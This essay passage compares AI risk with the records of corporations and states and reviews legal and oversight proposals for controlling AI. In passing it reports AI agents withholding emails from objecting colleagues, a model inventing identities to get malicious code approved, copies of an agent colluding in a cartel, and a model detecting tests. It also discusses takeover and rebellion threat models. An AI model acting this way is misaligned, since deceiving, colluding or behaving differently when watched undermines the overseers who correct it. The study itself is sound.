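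The agents that stopped emailing colleagues who objected had no prospect of promotion either. In a human office, most people would attribute such behaviour to fear or ambition, but the experiment suggests that narrow tasks and a shared goal can be enough to produce it. The social-technology view offers another possible explanation. The models learned from a great deal of human writing, much of it about offices, and may have picked up our habits. If so, the fault comes partly from the training data, and developers could train it out without changing how the organisation works. That is roughly what happened between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 in the consultancy and the sepsis task, though not in the news task.

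## What the record of corporations and states says about AI risk

Writers who see experience with institutions as a guide to AI have drawn very different lessons about how dangerous AI will be. Some are reassured that people have survived centuries of living among powerful organisations. Others say that corporations are the real danger and AI is a distraction. Danzig expects people to get used to AI, as they got used to government departments and markets.

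### An argument that also condemns corporations

The usual case for expecting an AI catastrophe rests on three claims. The first is that people will build systems more capable than any person, and that many of these will pursue goals by themselves, because such systems are useful. The second is that their goals will probably be disastrous, because nobody knows how to specify everything people care about, and almost any ambitious goal gives a system a reason to take resources that people need. For example, an AI that only maximises a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to raise revenue in ways that wreck society. The third is that such systems could take control of the future, either suddenly or by slowly accumulating money and power.

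*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) restates the case with "corporation" in place of "AI", as part of an objection to it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.) In this version, companies are more capable than any individual at many tasks, competition rewards those that pursue goals, nobody can write a company charter that covers everything people value, and companies accumulate money and power. One or two details about how developers train AI don't carry over, but Grace thinks the case doesn't need them.

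1. If the usual case is sound for AI, the same case is sound for corporations.
2. It is not sound for corporations, which cause real problems but have not destroyed humanity and do not seem likely to.

Conclusion: the usual case is not sound for AI as it stands.

Philosophers say the usual case "proves too much". If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about companies, something in it is wrong or missing, even if its conclusion about AI is true. Grace therefore does not infer that AI is safe. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

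### How much a clean record proves

The record behind the second premise is worse than it sounds. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company, seeking a monopoly on nutmeg, killed, starved, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the roughly 15,000 people of the Banda Islands. It then brought in enslaved workers to grow the nutmeg. The English East India Company kept collecting taxes in Bengal through the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates ten million. By 1803, according to the historian William Dalrymple, it had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's. The British government took over its territories only in 1858. These companies did to particular peoples roughly what the usual case for AI risk predicts for everyone, though they did not threaten humanity as a whole.

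Two centuries of modern companies is also a short record for judging the risk of a rare event. If companies had a constant 1.5 per cent chance each year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of 200 years without one would be 0.985^200, or about 5 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk that high. But a risk of 0.3 per cent a year would give a 55 per cent chance of 200 years without a catastrophe, and a 26 per cent chance of at least one in the next hundred years.

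Even this overstates how informative the record is about extinction. If a company had ended humanity, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that it hasn't happened. Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence, because people survive to study them.

Still, very few people who worry about AI expect ordinary companies to end the world. They mostly reject Grace's first premise and say that companies and AI systems differ in important ways.

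### Differences that could make AI more dangerous

Unlike an AI system, a company has people in it who can refuse to take part in some kinds of harm. According to Arbital, tobacco companies have treated the outside world with complete indifference, but even their staff would object to being turned into paperclips. This refers to the "paperclip maximiser", a standard imaginary example of an AI that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. A company rarely pursues an interest that conflicts with the personal interests of all its directors, employees and shareholders, but an AI system could.

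Companies are also small compared with the rest of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, roughly one person in 3,900. To become more powerful than everyone else, a company would have to grow enormously and still keep its staff working towards the same goal. AI developers can add computers instead of people. The usual argument for AI risk therefore depends on developers continuing to build more capable systems until one is stronger than humanity, even if the first superhuman system is not.

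Arbital lists the groups that surround a company: rival firms, alliances of firms, governments, the public and trading partners. These groups are much like the company itself, made up of people who think at the same speed. This gives the company reasons to behave well. For example, if it cheats a supplier, it may have no supplier next year. An AI system that could take what it wanted from the supplier would not need to keep its promises.

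An AI system might escape this balance with only a small lead. Arbital imagines two projects, one two months behind the other. A two-month lead is rarely decisive between human companies. But if the leading system thinks a thousand times as fast as people, it gets the equivalent of 167 years of human thought before its rival catches up. It could use some of that time to improve its own methods and extend the lead.

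This reasoning assumes that nobody else improves. In 1532, 168 Spanish soldiers set out to conquer the Inca Empire, with help from an epidemic and local allies. Fewer modern soldiers could probably have done it. That doesn't mean a single soldier will eventually be able to conquer the world, since no soldier today could hold even a small city alone. Other people's weapons have improved too, and anyone who wants to seize power needs accomplices, who have to wonder whether someone betraying the government will also betray them.

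AI systems might likewise keep one another in check, and so far no developer has been without competitors. But rivals restrain one another only if they don't collude. Copies of one model may find it much easier to trust each other than human plotters do. In a simulation by Andon Labs, vending-machine agents formed a cartel even though different instances ran competing businesses.

### The missing premises

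Grace anticipates most of these differences. She accepts that companies might be harmless because they consist of people, are not clever enough or do not pursue their goals coherently. She replies that the case for AI risk must then include those points, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. Her comparison is most useful for showing that the usual case needs at least three more premises.

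- The system can carry out its plans without the cooperation of people who might refuse.
- It can overpower the rest of the world, including other AI systems, and not just outperform any individual.
- It pursues its goal consistently enough to take that opportunity when it arises.

Strong AI would by definition meet much of the first premise, at least for cognitive work. A system that needed people to build its factories and maintain its power stations would remain vulnerable for longer to people refusing to do that work.

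The second premise is harder to establish, because a system that outperforms every individual could still lose to all of them combined. Grace points out that money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and that the cleverest people do not run the world. Danzig adds that even a superintelligence "knows nothing without data". Even if it controlled weapons, it would have to find out how they worked and where its targets were. This limit is smaller now than when he wrote in January 2022, because AI agents can search for information, run programs and write to people who have the information they need.

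On the third premise, Grace distinguishes a system that maximises something from one that behaves like a person trying to achieve it. An AI of the second kind might run Walmart very profitably by forecasting demand and studying competitors. It would never consider taking control of its customers' brains, even if that would sell more groceries, because its training gave it the habits of a good manager but no general drive to maximise profit. Grace expects buyers to prefer such systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

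She also doubts that most goals make seizing power worthwhile. Gaining control of the universe would help her a little in finding romance, she writes, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. It might take an AI much less, but the usual argument for AI risk depends on the difference being large enough to make a takeover the best plan instead of a ridiculous one.

Recent AI behaviour gives only limited support to her hope for predictable systems. The Anthropic model that invented identities to get malicious code approved did not act like a rule-following employee. But it was trying to finish a task it had been given, which is very different from trying to control the world. Companies also show that a system can do great harm without being perfectly coherent. The two East India companies did so despite having quarrelling directors, corrupt officers and several aims at once.

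The comparison with corporations therefore weakens the argument that superhuman ability and imperfect goals are enough to cause a catastrophe. It does little to weaken the version with the three extra premises, because companies satisfy none of them fully. Finding out whether AI will satisfy them requires studying AI.

### Governments as the closer comparison

The most dangerous AI would presumably be the most powerful, so the comparison should include the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. The American and Chinese states are much larger and stronger than any company. Suppose people on another Earth, who had never formed a group larger than a family, asked us whether larger organisations were safe. We would mislead them badly if we told them about corporations and left out states.

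The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated in 1994 that governments had killed about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Many scholars think his estimate is too high, but even half of it would be more than all the deaths in the Second World War. Some of these governments meant to kill their victims, while others, like Mao's during the famine, pursued another goal and did not stop when people died.

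Governments have also built weapons that could kill a large part of humanity. Two or more states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 46 per cent, so the record cannot rule out a risk of that size. There have also been some very near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, but if the system had sent its warnings straight to the generals, they would have received this one.

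The difference in power between states and companies seems to matter more for safety than the difference in whom they serve. Democratic governments answer to their citizens, at least in principle, and companies answer mainly to their shareholders, which might make governments safer. But no government today would let a company keep nuclear weapons, which may be a large part of why no company has threatened anybody with them. The East India companies had their own armies, and their record suggests that some companies would use such power if they had it. So modern corporations look fairly safe because governments stronger than they are supervise them. Only other states can supervise a powerful state, and nothing yet exists that could reliably supervise a superintelligence.

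The record of states does not clearly confirm the case for AI catastrophe. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. Dictators die, their subordinates defect, and rival states resist them. But this record is much less reassuring than that of ordinary companies, and several of these limits exist because governments consist of mortal people who have to be persuaded or frightened into obeying.

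### Corporations as the real danger

Stross and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang start from the same resemblance and reach a different conclusion. In outline, they argue:

1. People who fear superintelligence imagine a system that pursues one goal regardless of the harm and escapes all outside control.
2. Large corporations already behave like this.

Conclusion: the fear of AI is really a fear of corporations, and corporations are what people should be dealing with.

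In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that, as it improves itself, decides to destroy civilisation and cover the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this AI does what every technology start-up would like to do, which is to grow exponentially and eliminate its competitors. He used to wonder why a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would never ask itself whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised corporations lack this kind of insight too. The people who run them have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

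Chiang thinks technology billionaires are sincere in their fears about AI. If they were only trying to distract people from their own conduct, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg would have had the most to gain, yet Zuckerberg was not worried about AI at all. Chiang believes that they cannot imagine moderation as a virtue and have therefore created "a devil in their own image". In a later interview quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he extended the point, saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

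Stross applies the comparison to particular companies. He says Tesla maximises batteries and SpaceX maximises payloads in orbit, but both also need revenue as an animal needs to breathe. He regards the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries as a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars. He calls Musk's worries about AI "mirror blind" because Musk already owns several machines of the kind he fears.

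### Whether this changes the subject

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that corporations and superintelligences would both optimise for a goal that leaves out most of what people value, but argues that this resemblance is no evidence that superintelligence will never exist or will be harmless. A fusion power plant would work like a star, but the existence of stars doesn't show that fusion power is impossible.

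Alexander is also suspicious of the claim that the billionaires are projecting their own faults onto machines, because anyone can invent such a story about any belief. For example, one could say that Einstein helped physics departments absorb money that might have gone to the humanities, and that he projected this onto the sky by imagining black holes, which swallow everything around them. That story would not be evidence about whether black holes exist. Alexander adds that Chiang has the history wrong, because the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and reached Silicon Valley's billionaires later.

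His more important point answers Chiang's puzzle about insight. Facebook knows, through its employees, that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand that its makers did not want a planet of strawberries and still grow them. Chiang's own example of corporations therefore undermines his suggestion that a really intelligent system would stop and reconsider.

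Several readers defended Chiang in the comments on Slate Star Codex's article. One argued that he was writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI only to describe it. On that reading, the essay could show that AI is harmless only if capitalism were harmless too, and Chiang believes the opposite. This describes most of the essay well, but Chiang also argues that the billionaires' fears do not necessarily reflect a real threat, because "superintelligence" is so vague that it could just as well mean a machine that proves theorems. Even if that machine were harmless, others might not be, and a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems might still try to take over everybody's computers to do it.

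Arbital calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. This criticism is fair to Chiang's conclusion but less fair to Stross's, because Stross gave a reason for setting superintelligence aside. He called the belief in self-improving AI a modern Christian heresy. That is a poor reason because, like Chiang's talk of projection, it is about the believers rather than the machines. Stross also expected new uses of ordinary AI, such as political propaganda aimed at individuals, to distort societies even more than corporations had, and he warned that the law handles real AI less well than companies because AI changes too fast.

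The second premise is also too simple. Stross himself says that existing companies, unlike the imaginary paperclip maximiser, have several aims, including those of whoever is currently in charge. Companies are also under some outside control. As Stross acknowledges, cars became much safer after governments required seat belts and other protection.

### Companies that build AI

Much of the argument for worrying about corporations instead of AI still holds without the word "instead". Corporations and AI can both be dangerous, and the dangers are connected because corporations are building the most capable AI. The usual case for AI risk already includes this connection in its example of a system that a company has told to maximise revenue.

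A company under commercial pressure may choose a worse goal for its AI than its own staff would. *Corporations as paperclip profit maximizers* describes how shareholders, quarterly earnings targets and the threat of a takeover push even well-meaning executives towards short-term profit. Such an executive might release a model before anyone has tested it properly because a competitor is about to release one, and this could be dangerous even if the model does not resemble a corporation.

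How a company earns money can also affect what its systems learn to do. Stross blames many of the web's faults on the decision, around 1995, to pay for it with advertising. Advertisers want attention, so social networks trained their software to show people whatever held their attention, including things that frightened or enraged them. Boing Boing disagrees that advertising was the cause, arguing that if readers had paid a small sum for each page, the same companies would have trained their software to extract as many of those payments as possible. The business model may likewise affect whether a company trains an AI assistant to be useful, to win approval, or to keep people talking.

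Danzig reaches a similar conclusion without sharing Stross's hostility to corporations. He expects the most immediate problems to come from how bureaucracies and markets use AI, and only then from AI itself. He seems right about the order in which problems will appear, but the first ones may not be the worst.

### Getting used to artificial systems

Danzig also uses history to explain why AI makes people uneasy.

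1. Bureaucracies and markets seemed artificial and dehumanising when they were new.
2. This feeling faded as people became familiar with them.
3. AI is a system of the same kind.

Conclusion: the feeling that AI is artificial and dehumanising is mostly a reaction to its novelty, and will also fade.

Danzig gives everyday examples of what people had to get used to. Markets replaced measures based on the body or on judgement, such as the foot or a heaped portion, with abstract standard units. Bureaucracies replaced rulers who knew their subjects with officials who were supposed to feel neither love nor hatred for them. People now find these changes ordinary. He cites the novelist Douglas Adams, who joked that people see whatever exists when they are born as natural, whatever appears while they are young as exciting, and whatever appears after they turn 35 as against the order of things.

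The joke suggests an explanation that Danzig does not pursue. The people who object to a new system may die without ever accepting it, leaving behind people who have known nothing else. Danzig quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who wrote that the market system was born in an agony that lasted from the thirteenth century until well into the nineteenth. People who lost the use of common land in that period did not benefit from later generations finding private land normal.

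Unease can also fade because people have made a system less harmful. A factory worker in 1830 had good reason to fear the labour market, and a worker today has less, partly because of laws on safety, working hours and unemployment. If the early critics had accepted the market as natural, they might not have fought for those laws. People can also get used to something that remains as dangerous as ever, such as nuclear weapons, which Danzig lists among the things that familiarity has made acceptable.

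His conclusion, however, is about the feeling that AI is unnatural, and he does not say that every objection will disappear. He expects complaints about systems whose decisions nobody can explain to last longer, and disputes about whose values they serve to grow. He also finds the history discouraging in the short run, because AI is spreading and changing faster than bureaucracies or markets did, so the adjustment could be even more painful.

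Societies took centuries to develop ways to restrain bureaucracies and markets, which were themselves developing over the same period, and armies took generations to work out how to supervise their soldiers. Danzig says that people will have to develop comparable controls for AI much faster. Stross illustrates the difficulty with the European rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them. He says the rule would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to follow people around the web.

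AI has one advantage over early bureaucracies and markets. They grew up in societies that had nothing of comparable power to restrain them, whereas AI is arriving in a world that already has courts, regulators, auditors and competing firms. But AI is changing those institutions as they try to control it, and some of them are among its most eager customers.

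## Controlling AI with the methods used on organisations

A method of controlling organisations can also work on AI, even if AI is not an institution, as long as AI has the features the method relies on.

### Supervision in place of a single test

Engineers usually test a machine before they accept it, and afterwards check it mainly for wear. Danzig thinks this approach suits AI badly, because an AI system changes with experience and meets situations that its testers never imagined. Employers have the same difficulty with new officials. They train and examine recruits, but decide how much authority to give them mainly by watching them work. Danzig wants overseers to treat AI systems similarly, with probation, regular audits of their records, and wider powers or removal depending on the results. In the disability programme, a new system might begin by recommending decisions to an examiner.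 If its record was good, it could start to grant claims by itself, and only much later to refuse them.

Probation requires a record long enough to show how often serious errors occur. If a system handles *n* cases without a serious error, its supervisors can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*, so they would need 3,000 such cases to rule out a rate of one in a thousand. An examiner who spends five hours on each file would take about eight years to build up that record, but software could do it in a day on old files whose correct answers are known. In this respect, probation suits AI better than people. However, the calculation assumes that later cases resemble the early ones and that nobody alters the system in between. Promoting an AI system by mistake also does more harm than promoting a person by mistake, because every copy of the system gains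 new powers at once.

Speed makes audits harder. Suppose a system decides 100,000 claims a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, while an auditor checks 20 of its decisions a day. The auditor will need 50 days on average to find the first mistake, and by then the system will have made about 5,000. An agency could hire more auditors, delay decisions until someone has checked a sample, or use other AI systems as checkers if they are unlikely enough to make the same mistakes. Danzig complains that the United States spends far more on developing AI than on training the lawyers, auditors and inspectors who will have to regulate it.

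Another way to deal with speed is an automatic pause. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading for any share whose price moves too far too fast. A pause can stop a trading program without anyone having to understand it, but someone has to choose the warning sign in advance. If an AI system that decides benefit claims were set to pause after a sudden jump in refusals, a steady bias against one kind of claimant would not trigger the pause.

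Supervision also relies on the supervised behaving much the same when nobody is checking. Volkswagen broke this assumption by selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which American researchers discovered by testing them outside the laboratory. AI systems can also detect tests. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes produced replies expressing a suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

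No employer can do that to an official on probation, so supervisors of AI have a tool that supervisors of people lack. Danzig's proposal also helps, because auditing real work is like testing the car on the road. But an audit reveals only what a system has already done. Audits work for benefit decisions, which an agency can reverse, but offer little protection against a system that behaves well until it can do something irreversible.

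### Companies without human members

The law controls people and companies partly by threatening them with penalties. It could threaten an AI system in the same way only if it could identify the system and take something away from it. One way to arrange this is to put the system in charge of a company.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already lets a computer program control a legal person. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose members can write most of its rules. The founder signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever the program decides, and then resigns as its only member. Critics doubted that an LLC could survive without members, so Bayern also described a version in which two LLCs own each other. An ordinary Delaware corporation would not work, because its directors must be human.

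In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) responded to Bayern's demonstration with alarm. A program that controlled a company would in effect have the company's rights, including privacy and the right to spend money on political campaigns, and it could set up more companies for other programs. LoPucki expected such companies to do best at crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over human rivals because the police cannot arrest a program and the threat of prison or death would not deter it. He imagined one that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

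### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that AI systems should run companies owned by identifiable people, because this would make the systems easier to control.

In a story set in 2030, a man lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a swarm of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who was running the agent that approved the connection. A court would struggle to determine how many AI agents took part, let alone which to blame.

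The law has to identify the person behind an AI agent, but Arbel and colleagues argue that this is not enough. If a Walmart employee commits a murder that no manager could have foreseen, punishing Walmart alone would not deter the next murderer. The penalty has to reach whoever makes the decision, and with AI it is hard to say who that is. In their analogy, Anna and Betty are identical twins. Punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty if the twins have separate aims, and if they care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame. The law therefore has to treat agents that share a goal as one unit, but nobody can reliably tell what an AI system's goals are.

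Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". It would own money and computing power, and could sue and be sued. A public registry would record its human owner. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything the manager signed with it as the company's act. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, for example to inspect a network without changing it, or to spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check each permission against the registry in a fraction of a second. Supervisors of the kind Danzig has in mind could use the same system to widen or withdraw an agent's powers one at a time.

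An AI system needs computing power to do anything, so a fine would set back almost any goal it might have. This would give it a reason to obey the law even if it didn't care about the law. It would also have a reason to guard the key that authorises payments, because no court would reverse a payment made with it. Suppose one agent is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second look up taxis to the airport, but not buy tickets. If managers trust the wrong agents, those agents will waste the company's money until it can no longer pay for computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those that behave like a single agent with stable goals, so the law would not have to work out which agents share a goal.

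### How much an A-corp could lose

An A-corp would be deterred only by what it could actually lose. Let *g* be its gain from breaking the law, *D* the damages a court would award, *A* everything the company has, including its future business, and *q* the chance that it has to pay. The threat works only if

*g* < *q* × (the smaller of *D* and *A*)

If *A* is $10,000 and *q* is one half, the expected loss is at most $5,000, even if the harm is millions of dollars. Any offence that earns more than $5,000 is therefore profitable on average. Legislators could require A-corps to hold more money, as they require drivers to carry insurance.

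Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might also pay out all the company's assets as a dividend, which would leave the AI with nothing to protect. They suggest that some owners would let a successful AI spend part of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

The prediction that A-corps would have stable goals is less secure than the case for a registry. Ordinary companies also guard their bank accounts and go bankrupt if they are badly run, yet their boards and departments still pursue conflicting goals. AI agents might be more consistent if they can judge one another's goals more accurately than people can, but whether they can is not yet known. Selection would also favour A-corps that keep their money, including those that break the law without getting caught. Companies are less dangerous than they might be partly because they pursue their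 goals so inconsistently, and if the prediction is right, A-corps would lack that safeguard.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to rebel. They reply that an AI with a legal way to become richer has less to gain from rebellion, and that other A-corps would defend the legal order they profit from. This reply is plausible only while an AI can earn more than it could seize, and it depends on the other A-corps not joining the rebellion.

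### Whether decisions must trace back to people

Chesterman (*From Slaves to Synths?*, 2026) thinks the comparison with corporations fails at an earlier point. Corporations are groups of people whose decisions ultimately trace to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be obscure even to its makers. If the law treated the system as a person, its makers could use that status to avoid liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Under such a rule, a manufacturer could tell the victim of a driverless car to sue the car, which would be an "empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

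The A-corp meets part of this objection, since it owns assets and has a named owner. But Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owner's liability, as the law does for shareholders. If an owner puts $50,000 into an A-corp that does $2 million of damage, the victims get $50,000 unless they can show that the owner was personally at fault or misused the company. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they could not practically have prevented would deter nothing. This overlooks that owners can always choose not to use the agent. Owners liable for the full $2 million would buy insurance, and might decide that some jobs were not worth the risk.

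Chesterman's claim about corporations is also a little too strong. A large company can do harm through many small decisions, none of them clearly wrong, and courts can then hold the company liable without finding a guilty individual. Such penalties work only if there are people who mind them, such as shareholders who lose money and managers who lose bonuses or jobs. An A-corp would have at least one such person, its owner, who would mind penalties up to the value of the investment.

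Chesterman prefers to keep the existing rule from electronic commerce, under which a contract made by a program binds the person who uses it. He would add stricter duties of oversight, traceable code, and a requirement to set money aside for possible harm. He accepts that legislators could create special companies for AI if the limits on liability were transparent, so the two proposals are closer than they first appear. Both rely on licences, lawsuits and fines, which work only if the state can enforce them, and Chesterman doubts that it could enforce them against a superintelligence.

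### State laws against AI personhood

American legislators are moving to rule out legal personality for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have considered or passed laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*, the bill's sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentioned people who try to marry AI companions.

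Most of these measures are not aimed at Bayern's companies or the A-corp, where the legal person is the company and the AI that runs it has no legal status of its own. In April 2026, for example, Tennessee's legislature sent the governor a bill that excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Companies are not natural persons either, and Tennessee, like Wyoming, already recognises "decentralized autonomous organizations", businesses whose members can leave governance to software.

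A bill in Ohio would go further by denying AI systems legal rights as managers, property owners and spouses, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* (2026). A ban on AI managers would rule out the A-corp in Ohio, along with the risks that worry LoPucki. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws permanently settle the question while research on AI minds continues. A later legislature could repeal them, though with majorities like Oklahoma's that may take a long time.

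### Responsibility inside an agency

Government agencies need a different kind of control, because voters want to know which official to blame. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn of "ethics sinks", which form when people treat a system as responsible even though it cannot be held accountable, leaving nobody accountable for the result. They propose three rules for agencies that use AI.

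1. A human being is accountable for every decision that AI affects, and the line of accountability is clear and fair.
2. The people who use a system can check that its output is correct.
3. The agency uses AI only where it does not weaken either of the agency's two purposes, which are to carry out the law faithfully and to keep the state stable over the long term.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that an AI system cannot itself be responsible, whether or not it is conscious. Agencies control officials through rewards and penalties, which work because people can't stop caring about losing their jobs, standing or freedom. A programmer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response or erase the system's memory of being punished. Schmitz and Bryson compare deleting a faulty program to swatting a fly, which nobody would describe as holding the fly responsible.

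This argument also bears on the A-corp. The proposal by Arbel and colleagues requires only an AI that changes its behaviour when the costs change, as many AI agents do, but Schmitz and Bryson want a guarantee that it will keep doing so. An owner could stop an AI from trying to protect its company's assets, but would then risk losing them. The guarantee is therefore about as strong as the owner's financial stake. A government agency has no owner with money at risk, so Schmitz and Bryson seem to be right at least about agencies.

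Their second rule is the hardest to follow. They argue that officials can check a system without understanding how it works. For example, if it lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can compare the list with the documents. They think such checks will remain possible as long as people can read both the laws agencies start from and the decisions they produce. But a clear letter refusing a benefit can still be wrong, and somebody has to read the file to find out. An examiner who needs an hour for this can take responsibility for seven or eight claims a day, however many the software could decide. An agency could instead make officials answer for the system's overall error rate, which they can estimate from a sample, but then nobody would have checked most claimants' files.

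An agency in a hurry may still name a responsible official but not give that person time to check the system's decisions. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The official takes the blame for a system he or she could not control, as an officer under Robodebt might have done by approving an averaged income. Schmitz and Bryson therefore insist that accountable officials must also have real discretion, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

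The third rule protects the variety of conscience among officials, who sometimes question instructions or expose wrongdoing. Schmitz and Bryson think this variety helps to keep a state stable. Accountability to superiors does not replace it, because it gives no protection when the superiors themselves act wrongly. An agency that replaces many of its officials with AI may carry out new policies faster and resist bad ones less. Schmitz and Bryson accept that a hostile government could turn an efficient, transparent system against the constitution, and suggest that agencies test their systems for this danger in advance.

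### What corporate law has failed to control

Anyone who uses the company as a way to control AI will also take on its weaknesses. LoPucki describes how American states compete for the fees they earn by registering companies. A company can choose the state with the rules it likes best, and move if the rules change. Many legal scholars think this competition produces better law, but LoPucki thinks it is a race to "no meaningful regulation at all", because companies would prefer none. If one state banned companies run by AI, they could register in another state or abroad.

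States also often do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to change this with a law that required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The A-corp depends on a public record of owners, so its supporters would have to persuade legislators to demand more openness from AI-run companies than they now demand from ordinary ones. Arbel and colleagues would have sellers of computing power and other businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This could work for AI systems that need a large data centre, but it would be hard to enforce against small models that run on an ordinary computer.

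Owners have also learned to divide a business into companies that each have too little money to be worth suing. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case of 1966, a taxi had badly injured a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court ruled that this arrangement alone did not make Carlton personally liable. The owner of a thousand AI agents could similarly put each one in its own A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this, but the states that would set that cost also compete to make registration cheap.
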